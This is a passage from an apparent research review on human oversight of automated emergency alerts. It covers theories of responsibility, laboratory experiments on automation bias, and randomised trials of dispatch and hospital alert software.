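The best reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the system knowing how often it fails. An agency that sets its threshold to miss about 5% of fires has accepted that it will miss some. Matthias anticipates this and answers that a statistic can't rule out a particular error, so it can't settle who is responsible for one. But people are often responsible for risks they impose without knowing who will be harmed, as a speeding driver is. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggests, though it remains where nobody could have foreseen the kind of failure, for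 example because the software changed itself after the agency tested it. Even then, the victims need not bear the cost alone. Matthias points out that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a different danger, that people will blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology.

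One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made a serious mistake by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But no gauge in the control room directly showed the water level they needed. They had to infer it from another tank, and because that tank stayed full, they got it wrong. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

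Official standards can produce the same result. Under the aviation rules that Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes the trouble, only the pilot can be found to have failed. A contract for fire cameras could work the same way. If the vendor's only duty is to deliver 95% of fires to the agency's screen within three minutes, any later failure counts as the reviewer's, even if the screen was badly designed.

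Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not see that anything was wrong. Emergency reviewers are more exposed to blame because a burned street makes the news the same day and the log records that the reviewer was shown the alert.

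Sometimes, though, the operator did make the decisive mistake. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. The idea of a moral crumple zone explains who tends to be blamed, but an inquiry still has to establish how much control the reviewer had. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which analyses such arrangements using tools from computer science, also finds that failures are often outside the person's control and urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating".

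#### Many hands

In a 1996 article on accountability in computing, which Elish discusses, Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 to illustrate the "problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to tell what any key individual was responsible for. This problem can lead to a moral crumple zone. If an inquiry cannot work out who contributed what to the threshold, the waiting time and the staffing, the duty officer may be the only person it can name.

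A person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. If three managers all signed the staffing plan knowing that one officer could not cover an August night, each is fully responsible for signing. Responsibility is harder to assign when everybody acted reasonably but their decisions together caused a failure. Suppose the vendor added a three-minute wait to reduce false alarms, and a manager who did not know about it cut the night shift to one officer. Either change might have been harmless alone. The responsibility then lies with whoever had the job of checking how the parts worked together or, if nobody had that job, with the leaders who failed to assign it. Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight requires an organisation to designate and train particular people and give each of them clear tasks.

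### What control would have to mean

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for human control, meant to prevent a responsibility gap. They write mainly about weapons but intend the account for other systems too. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence what happens.

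The first condition, *tracking*, requires the whole system, including its operators and screens, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. It must also be able to respond correctly if these change. The paper's example is software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A smoke detector that had learned to flag summer haze could fail in the same way in winter. The condition also covers priorities. If an agency cares more about a fire beside a school than one on a bare ridge, a queue sorted only by the model's confidence does not track that reason.

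The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets both parts of the condition, because programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A fire service would be in this position if the duty officer had to answer for missed fires but only the vendor's engineers knew that the detector often missed smoke without flame.

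Tracing also applies to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make that check possible. A nurse on her first night has had no chance to check, but one who has worked with forty alerts a shift for a year and never reported the problem therefore bears some responsibility for it. If she reported it and her managers did nothing, they bear far more.

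Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that existing accounts of meaningful human control are ambiguous, partly about whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers or legislators, even when it does not always track the operator's. A dispatch system could therefore be under meaningful human control while the dispatcher controls very little. This is acceptable if the aim is to make sure that somebody is in control, but meeting both conditions for such control does not show that the reviewer deserves the blame.

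### Rules that require a person

Governments often respond to worries about AI by requiring human involvement. Drawing on work by the scholar Ben Green, *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty government policies do so in the United States alone. Green argues that such rules can legitimise flawed tools, because the promise of oversight makes the tools seem safe to adopt even though people often cannot provide it. According to the paper, the failures he catalogues include automation bias and reviewers who approve outputs without real scrutiny. Green would move the burden from individual overseers to institutions.

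Suppose a county is offered a smoke detector whose alerts are right 9% of the time. The council would never let it send engines by itself. But under the contract, a trained officer will check every alert, so the council approves the detector without asking how many alerts about real fires officers reject.

The main reply to Green's criticism is that a tool can be unacceptable on its own but still worth using with a reviewer, as in the earlier worked example, where the detector was about as accurate as this one. The criticism is strongest when an agency has not measured what its reviewers add and treats their presence as proof of safety.

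Crootof and colleagues object to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it, without asking how the two will work together. The result can have the weaknesses of both, for example when a reviewer slows down a fast system but is still too rushed to use her own judgement. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or machines should decide, but they want lawmakers to regulate the whole system and to be clear about what the person is there to do.

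"Humans in the Loop" lists nine kinds of role for a person involved in an automated decision, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, providing accountability and adding friction. A reviewer needs information and time to correct errors, and she needs to be able to explain her decision afterwards to provide accountability. Adding friction means slowing a decision down, which could be fatal in a cardiac arrest. The common view of blame doesn't distinguish between these roles. A service may appoint a reviewer so that somebody can answer for decisions, and then judge her as if it had equipped her to catch every error.

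There is still a good case for naming a decision-maker, even an imperfect one. If responsibility belongs only to "the system", a bereaved family may find nobody to question. People can give reasons for their decisions, as Crootof and colleagues acknowledge, although it is disputed how far they invent those reasons afterwards. A reviewer who knows she will have to explain her decisions also has a reason to complain about bad staffing before anyone is hurt.

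These arguments support accountability in Bovens's sense, but they do not show that the reviewer deserves blame for every bad outcome. Excessive blame can also make review worse by distorting the reviewer's threshold for confirming an alert. A service can name its reviewers and require explanations from all of them, but it should discipline a reviewer only when she had adequate authority, knowledge and time and the failure was mainly hers.

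### What to settle before an emergency

Each position has practical consequences for the agency, the vendor and the reviewer.

| Position | Agency | Vendor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last word decides | Provide authority, information and time | Send the evidence with the alert | Judge each alert carefully |
| Real authority | Limit alerts per shift | Show more than a score | Record which alerts she could investigate |
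| Responsibility gap | Arrange compensation for blameless failures | Disclose error rates and announce software changes | Report unexpected behaviour |
| Moral crumple zone | Keep records of staffing and threshold decisions | Accept tests that include the handover | Report poor screens and missing information |
| Many hands | Put one official in charge of the whole chain | Name who sets the threshold | Know whom to warn |
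| Meaningful human control | Ensure that someone both knows the limits and accepts responsibility | Make the system easy to check | Check it before relying on it |
| Green | Show that review works before buying | Supply data for that test | Take part in the test |
| Crootof and colleagues | State what the reviewer is for | Design the screen for that job | Ask which job comes first |

Before agreeing to a staffing plan, a manager can estimate the review time needed by multiplying the expected number of alerts by the minutes each check takes. Measuring a reviewer's real authority is harder. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but a reviewer who rarely overrides alerts may be passive or may be working with an accurate system. A supervisor can tell the difference by occasionally inserting alerts known to be false and seeing whether the reviewer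 rejects them.

Some conditions for holding a reviewer responsible cannot be met. For example, no staffing plan will give a dispatcher ten minutes to review a cardiac arrest alert. Aghion and Tirole describe an alternative in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can stop the project later, at some loss. A dispatch centre could send an ambulance on every cardiac arrest alert and let the dispatcher call it back after questioning the caller. She would then be responsible for wrongly recalling an ambulance, but she would have more time and information for that decision. If a service has too few ambulances for this and keeps the thirty-second review, a senior manager should record how many cardiac arrests the service expects to miss and accept responsibility for keeping it.

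## Laboratory experiments on experts given machine advice

A service rarely knows how many real emergencies its reviewers reject, because nobody ever learns whether many of the rejected alerts were real. In a laboratory, experimenters know the right answer to every case. They can also deliberately have the machine give wrong advice and see whether people catch the mistake or copy it.

### Missed problems and wrong instructions

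Psychologists began this work in the 1990s with aircraft cockpits. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues described two kinds of error that automation can cause. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite other evidence against it. A fire officer makes an omission error if she overlooks visible smoke because no alert came. She makes a commission error if she sends engines in response to a false smoke alert when a second camera would have shown that the smoke was fog.

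*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in just over an hour. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

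The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Even though the correct reading was on the same screen, students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. An agency that looked only at this total would consider the aid a success and could easily miss the new errors it caused.

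Too much faith in the aid does not fully explain these errors. On average, students thought it announced about 81% of events, but it announced 94%. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some learned in training that they must verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures made a significant difference. Students who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

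These results are discouraging for a service that relies on a confirmation box or a second signature. However, the second student in each pair also had to work on 75 multiplication problems, so a colleague with nothing else to do might catch more errors.

### Does accountability make reviewers more accurate?

If people make more errors when they feel that a machine has taken over responsibility, holding them accountable for the result might help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this on students and found that the effect depended on what the students were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors.

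The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots in simulated flights that they would be accountable. This had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already feel accountable. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students. The experimenters did not control who felt accountable, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

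*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy gives them a reason to examine each alert more carefully, whereas the lopsided penalties discussed earlier only change how readily they act on one.

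### Instructions and descriptions

The wording of a machine's advice can also change how readily people follow it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment on this with 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were supposed to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The experimenters varied the man's race and religion at random, so one participant could read about a white man while another read the same story about a Black man.

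One group decided without help, and four others received advice from either a biased or an unbiased language model. The biased model recommended calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. Adam and colleagues created this bias by training GPT-2, an early language model, on just 2,000 short example sentences.

Some participants saw the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", and others saw it as a description, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model's recommendation was medical help, participants in the description groups saw no flag.

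Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men. When clinicians received biased instructions, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For example, odds 1.54 times as high would raise a 30% chance of calling the police to about 40%. With biased instructions, non-experts' odds were 1.55 times as high for Black men and 1.72 times as high for Muslim men. Biased descriptions produced no significant difference in either group.

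Adam and colleagues also measured how much the model's advice influenced each group. The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model favoured it. A figure of 1 means the advice had no influence.

| Form of advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Instruction, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Description, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 (not significant) |
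| Description, biased model | 0.87 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |

The estimates of the advice's influence on clinicians are stronger evidence for the effect of wording than the racial comparison is. They were 2.82 with biased instructions and 0.87 with biased descriptions, and their margins of error do not overlap. In the racial comparison, the odds ratio for Black men among clinicians who saw biased descriptions was 1.12, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.65, so the experiment cannot rule out that biased descriptions produced a disparity as large as biased instructions did.

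Descriptions also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, especially on non-experts. If a dispatch centre changed its alert from "send an ambulance" to "possible cardiac arrest", its dispatchers might copy fewer of the software's mistakes but also ignore more of its correct warnings. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger, because it measured unequal treatment and did not score decisions as right or wrong. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants more careful to avoid acting on their own prejudices.

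### Expertise and wrong advice

The clinicians in this experiment were about as vulnerable to biased instructions as people without clinical training. Adam and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts rated machine advice lower in quality than non-experts did, but made about as many errors when the advice was wrong.

Wrong advice can also make experts less accurate. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients in written scenarios. The clinicians chose less accurately when they received incorrect AI recommendations than when they received none. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that incorrect AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions.

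An agency therefore can't assume that senior staff will catch a detector's mistakes. Testing reviewers on ordinary cases shows how well they judge fires or patients, but the agency also needs to test them on cases where the machine has already given a wrong answer.

### People and machines together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Such experiments can show whether AI improves a person's decisions and whether the person improves on the AI's. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

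Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
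| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice therefore usually helped people, but when the AI alone was better than the people alone, the two together usually did worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

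Results varied widely between the experiments behind this average. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI both judged every case, whereas a reviewer in most alert systems sees only the cases the software has flagged. Accuracy scores also don't reflect how much worse a missed fire is than a wasted trip. Still, the result is a warning to any agency whose detector has become more accurate than its reviewers.

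Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, these combinations did better than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments the gain could be due to chance.

### Explanations, feedback and practice

Designers often try to help reviewers by showing how confident the machine is or why it reached its answer. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, neither made a significant difference on average. A plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and Adam and colleagues mention research in which explanations made people worse at detecting the machine's mistakes.

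Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the machine. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

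Feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw explanations. In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the confidence interval included zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. Still, the pattern makes sense because people who find out when the machine was wrong can learn which explanations to distrust.

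Emergency reviewers often lack that feedback. A dispatcher may never hear whether the patient had a cardiac arrest, and an officer who wrongly rejects an alert learns of the mistake only if somebody later reports a fire. Where real emergencies are rare, feedback could also make reviewers even more likely to dismiss alerts, an effect Caruso and colleagues found in visual search. A service might therefore do better to include known real fires in its feedback than to report only the outcomes of a normal week, when nearly every alert is false. No experiment described here has tested that remedy on emergency reviewers.

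Short experiments also miss changes that come with long use. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose dispatchers recognise 78% of cardiac arrests without alerts and 88% on their first shift with them. After six months with alerts they recognise only 83%, because they have grown tired of false alerts. The *immediate effect* is a gain of 10 percentage points, and the *habituation effect* is a loss of 5. Their sum, the *global effect*, is a gain of 5, which is the difference between working with alerts all along and never having them.

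If the service then switches the alerts off and dispatchers recognise only 74%, the *skilling effect* is a loss of 4 points, meaning their unaided judgement is worse than it was before the alerts arrived. A one-session experiment measures roughly the immediate effect, which in this example is twice the long-run gain.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that gives some people the software and takes it away from others, at staggered times in both groups. They warn against the common shortcut of showing each person the machine's advice on a random selection of cases. If the advice has already changed how people work, their decisions on the other cases no longer show how they would perform without it.

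### Whether the reviewer is still the stronger judge

Given Vaccaro and colleagues' results, it matters whether people or machines are more accurate alone. Machines working alone now make some medical diagnoses more accurately than people do.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study, published in *Science*, of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reported that the system was right in 80% of cases based on US emergency department records, compared with 47% for physicians. On 304 very difficult published cases, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with access to textbooks and the internet, and 22% without it.

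*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, describes the test, in which the AI or the physician asks questions and orders tests step by step, as a doctor would with a new patient, and then gives a diagnosis. An important limit of the comparison on the difficult cases is that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, while hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams.

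An AI model also did better in a second study in *Science*. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients. At triage, when staff first assess a patient, the model named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for a physician. The test used only text, so it left out X-rays and the patient's appearance.

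In both studies, the researchers compared physicians with an AI, but no physician checked the AI's diagnosis before it counted, so neither study tested human review. The Microsoft study was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has since begun a study with Beth Israel in the hospital's emergency department and wards.

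The emergency figures do show how selective a reviewing physician would need to be. Suppose the AI diagnoses 100 cases and gets 20 wrong, and the physician reviewing its answers would get 47 right by herself. At best, she is right in all 20 cases the AI got wrong. Her other 27 correct answers then match the AI's, which leaves 53 cases in which the AI is right and she is wrong. If she insisted on her own diagnosis every time they disagreed, she would correct 20 errors and introduce 53. To improve on the AI, she would have to be more than 2.65 times as likely to insist when she is right as when she is wrong. If she is right in only ten of the 20 cases the AI got wrong, she would have to be more than 4.3 times as likely.

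Some physicians may manage this, particularly if they can see or hear something that the AI cannot. A dispatcher's task is much narrower than a full diagnosis, so these results do not show that software would judge a call better than a dispatcher would. But they make it unsafe to assume that the person is the better judge just because she has the final say.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Few of these experiments resemble a night shift at a command centre. In Skitka's simulator, participants had to respond to something every 40 seconds on average, and 94% of the aid's instructions were correct. In Blomberg and colleagues' trial, fewer than one in five of the software's cardiac arrest alerts were correct. People may stop checking a machine that they rarely see make mistakes, but if most of its alerts are false they may instead stop believing them. The classic experiments on automation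 bias are therefore a better guide to how people review very accurate systems than to how they respond after a long run of false alarms.

Time pressure differs too. Skitka's students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, but Adam and colleagues excluded participants who finished their survey in under five minutes. Excluding them is a sensible way to remove careless answers from an online survey, but the results therefore provide little evidence about decisions made in a hurry.

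Even experiments that closely match the structure of a reviewer's job can involve very different work. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people accepted or flagged values that an AI had extracted, much as a reviewer confirms or rejects an alert. But the values came from corporate reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and no lives depended on the participants' answers.

Emergency reviewers also work in teams. A dispatcher can ask a supervisor to listen in, and a nurse can ask a colleague to look at the patient. The second person may catch errors that someone working alone would miss, or each may assume that the other has checked.

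Finally, students who take part for course credit do not risk their careers. A professional whose job is at stake may check more carefully, or she may follow the machine because that is easier to defend. She can point to the system's recommendation if she confirms a false alert, but she will be on record as having overruled the system if she rejects a true one.

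## Randomised trials in dispatch centres and hospitals

A randomised trial randomly assigns working dispatchers, nurses or doctors to see an alert or not. The groups are otherwise similar, so a difference in their results is probably due to the alert. Such trials are rare in emergency dispatch. Lee and colleagues searched six databases for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only two randomised trials, one from Copenhagen and one from Sweden.

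### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A dispatcher has to recognise a cardiac arrest before telling the caller to start chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which covers 1.8 million people, has software that recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from what the caller and dispatcher have said so far. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of the software that ran from September 2018 to December 2019.

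Whenever the probability passed the threshold, the software randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or only recorded it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board at once.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the software's alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when the alerts were hidden. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .15). Both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, some 20 seconds longer than the software.

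These figures cover only 654 of the 5,242 calls in the trial. Another 4,283 calls had false alerts, meaning that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no record of an arrest, and Blomberg and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. Excluding them is fair to both groups, because showing an alert to a dispatcher hardly affects whether the patient's heart has stopped. But the main result therefore cannot show whether visible false alerts led dispatchers to send more unnecessary ambulances.

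The trial also left out arrests that the software missed, because it included only calls that set off an alert. It therefore could not detect omission errors. Lee and colleagues summarise a later study of the software's mistakes, which found that the software often missed arrests when callers described the symptoms misleadingly, said that the patient was breathing normally or had trouble with the language. Such calls are also hard for dispatchers, so dispatchers may be least able to recognise an arrest when the software misses it.

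The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without visible alerts. If the alerts taught them what to listen for, they would have improved on the calls without alerts too, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Wang and Baiocchi warn about this problem.

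### If dispatchers had obeyed every alert

Blomberg and colleagues also calculated that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if both groups had acted on every alert. In 22 of these, the dispatcher saw the alert but still missed the arrest, and in the other 32 the alert was hidden.

Most of the 4,283 false alerts would not have led to an extra full response, because dispatchers had already sent a full cardiac arrest response to about two thirds of those patients. Acting on the rest would have added 1,519 full responses and raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is about 28 extra full responses for each extra arrest recognised.

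This ratio is much worse than the software's overall record of between four and five false alerts for every true one, because dispatchers had already recognised most of the real arrests on their own. Only about 3.4% of the alerts that would have changed the response were real. Under the earlier rule for confirming an alert, a service should still act on these alerts if leaving one arrest unrecognised does more harm than 28 unnecessary full responses. A city with idle ambulances at most hours might readily accept that many unnecessary responses, but a city where patients are already waiting might not.

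The 22 arrests are a better measure of human review than the 54, because those are the only calls in which a dispatcher saw an alert and did not act on it. Blomberg and colleagues do not break down the 1,519 extra responses by group. If dispatchers handled false alerts alike in both groups, about 750 of those responses belong to the group that saw alerts. On that estimate, the dispatchers' review avoided roughly 34 unnecessary responses for each of the 22 arrests it missed.

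Patients in cardiac arrest need chest compressions as well as an emergency response. Dispatchers who saw alerts started compression instructions in 206 of the 318 calls. The other 112 callers got none, although dispatchers had failed to recognise the arrest in only 22 cases. Some of those callers could not reach the patient, but a service that required dispatchers to obey every alert would still have to find out why so many recognised arrests led to no instructions.

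### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

When an ambulance comes free, dispatchers sometimes have to choose between two or more waiting patients. The Swedish MADLAD trial, reported by Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a tool that ranks those patients by risk. It ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in two regions with a combined population of about half a million. It included only adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance but not lights and sirens.

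The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on her screen, and the software randomly assigned the case to one of two groups. In one group, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange otherwise. In the other, the software hid the scores. In both groups, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before making her own choice.

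Spangler and colleagues judged the choice by the first vital signs that the ambulance crew measured, such as pulse, breathing and temperature. The National Early Warning Score, a standard hospital scale, combines these into one number. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the patient who got the first ambulance had the highest score or tied for it.

| How the first ambulance was assigned | Share of correct choices |
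|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the tool | 68.3% |
| The tool's choice every time (calculated) | 72.2% |

Choosing at random would often have been correct because most cases involved only two patients and ties counted as correct. Dispatchers working alone beat chance by 6.8 percentage points, and the tool added another 5.8. The tool also seems to have saved time, although Spangler and colleagues had not planned to analyse this. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the tool and 202 without it. The trial was not designed to show whether better choices helped any patient survive or recover.

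#### How far to trust the result

Spangler and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,500 cases, but they stopped at 1,245 to meet the deadline for a doctoral thesis that included the trial. This is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, which tends to exaggerate the effect. They had also written the main analysis before extracting the outcomes. The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the tool as without it, with a confidence interval from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63.

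The p-value of 0.047 is only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Between 4% and 5% of the vital signs were missing, so the researchers used a program to fill the gaps with plausible values drawn partly at random. They found that starting the program from a different random number could raise the p-value above 0.05. They therefore ask readers not to treat the p-value as a pass or a fail.

The two groups were also uneven in size. Before exclusions, 969 cases had gone to the group with the tool and 876 to the group without it. Random assignment with equal odds would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers who got no recommendation tried again. The software kept an identical repeat in the same group, but a dispatcher could get a new random assignment by adding another patient. Patients in the two groups were similar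 in age and sex, which suggests that the damage to the comparison was limited. Lee and colleagues nevertheless rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

#### What the overrides cost

Dispatchers picked the patient the tool recommended 80.9% of the time when they could see the recommendation, and 54.0% of the time when they could not. The advice clearly changed decisions, which the Copenhagen trial could not show. One likely reason is that following the advice required no extra resources, because one patient was going to get the ambulance anyway. In Copenhagen, a dispatcher who accepted an alert had to commit a second vehicle and a physician, and most alerts were false.

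The estimate of 72.2% comes from a post hoc analysis, which the researchers did not plan before the trial. Researchers can run many such analyses and notice only the striking ones, so a post hoc result needs confirming in a new trial. This trial also had no group of dispatchers who had to follow the tool. Spangler and colleagues took the cases in which dispatchers saw its advice and counted how often the patient it recommended turned out to be the sickest. Some of the patients who waited longer may have got better or worse before a crew examined them.

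Dispatchers overrode the tool in 19.1% of cases, and the whole gap between 68.3% and 72.2% must come from those cases. If the estimate is accurate, the tool's choice in them was correct about 20 percentage points more often than the dispatcher's. The pairing would then not meet Campagner and colleagues' condition for success, that a person's overrides are right more often than wrong. However, the outcome measure consists entirely of vital signs. A dispatcher who sent the ambulance to someone in severe pain with a normal pulse may have had a good reason, but the choice would still count as an error.

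The colours on the screen made almost no difference to how often dispatchers followed the model's advice. They followed it 81.7% of the time when its confidence was high and 80.3% when it was low, even though the patient it recommended was the sickest in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and only 67.4% of the others. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following the tool when its confidence was high and leaving the other cases to dispatchers would have produced 71.8% correct choices, almost as many as following the tool every time. This is the selective referral described earlier, and it would have left dispatchers in charge of about half the decisions with very little loss of accuracy.

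The odds that dispatchers would follow the tool fell by an estimated 2% a month, which would add up over nearly four years, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### Warnings about hospital patients

Trials in hospitals are larger than those in dispatch centres, and some recent ones count deaths. Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by early 2024 had deaths as its main outcome.

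*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 15,965 patients and 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. The trial's AI model uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. If the risk was higher than that of 95% of people in earlier data, the patient's physician received a warning message and a report, and decided what to do. About one patient in ten exceeded this threshold.

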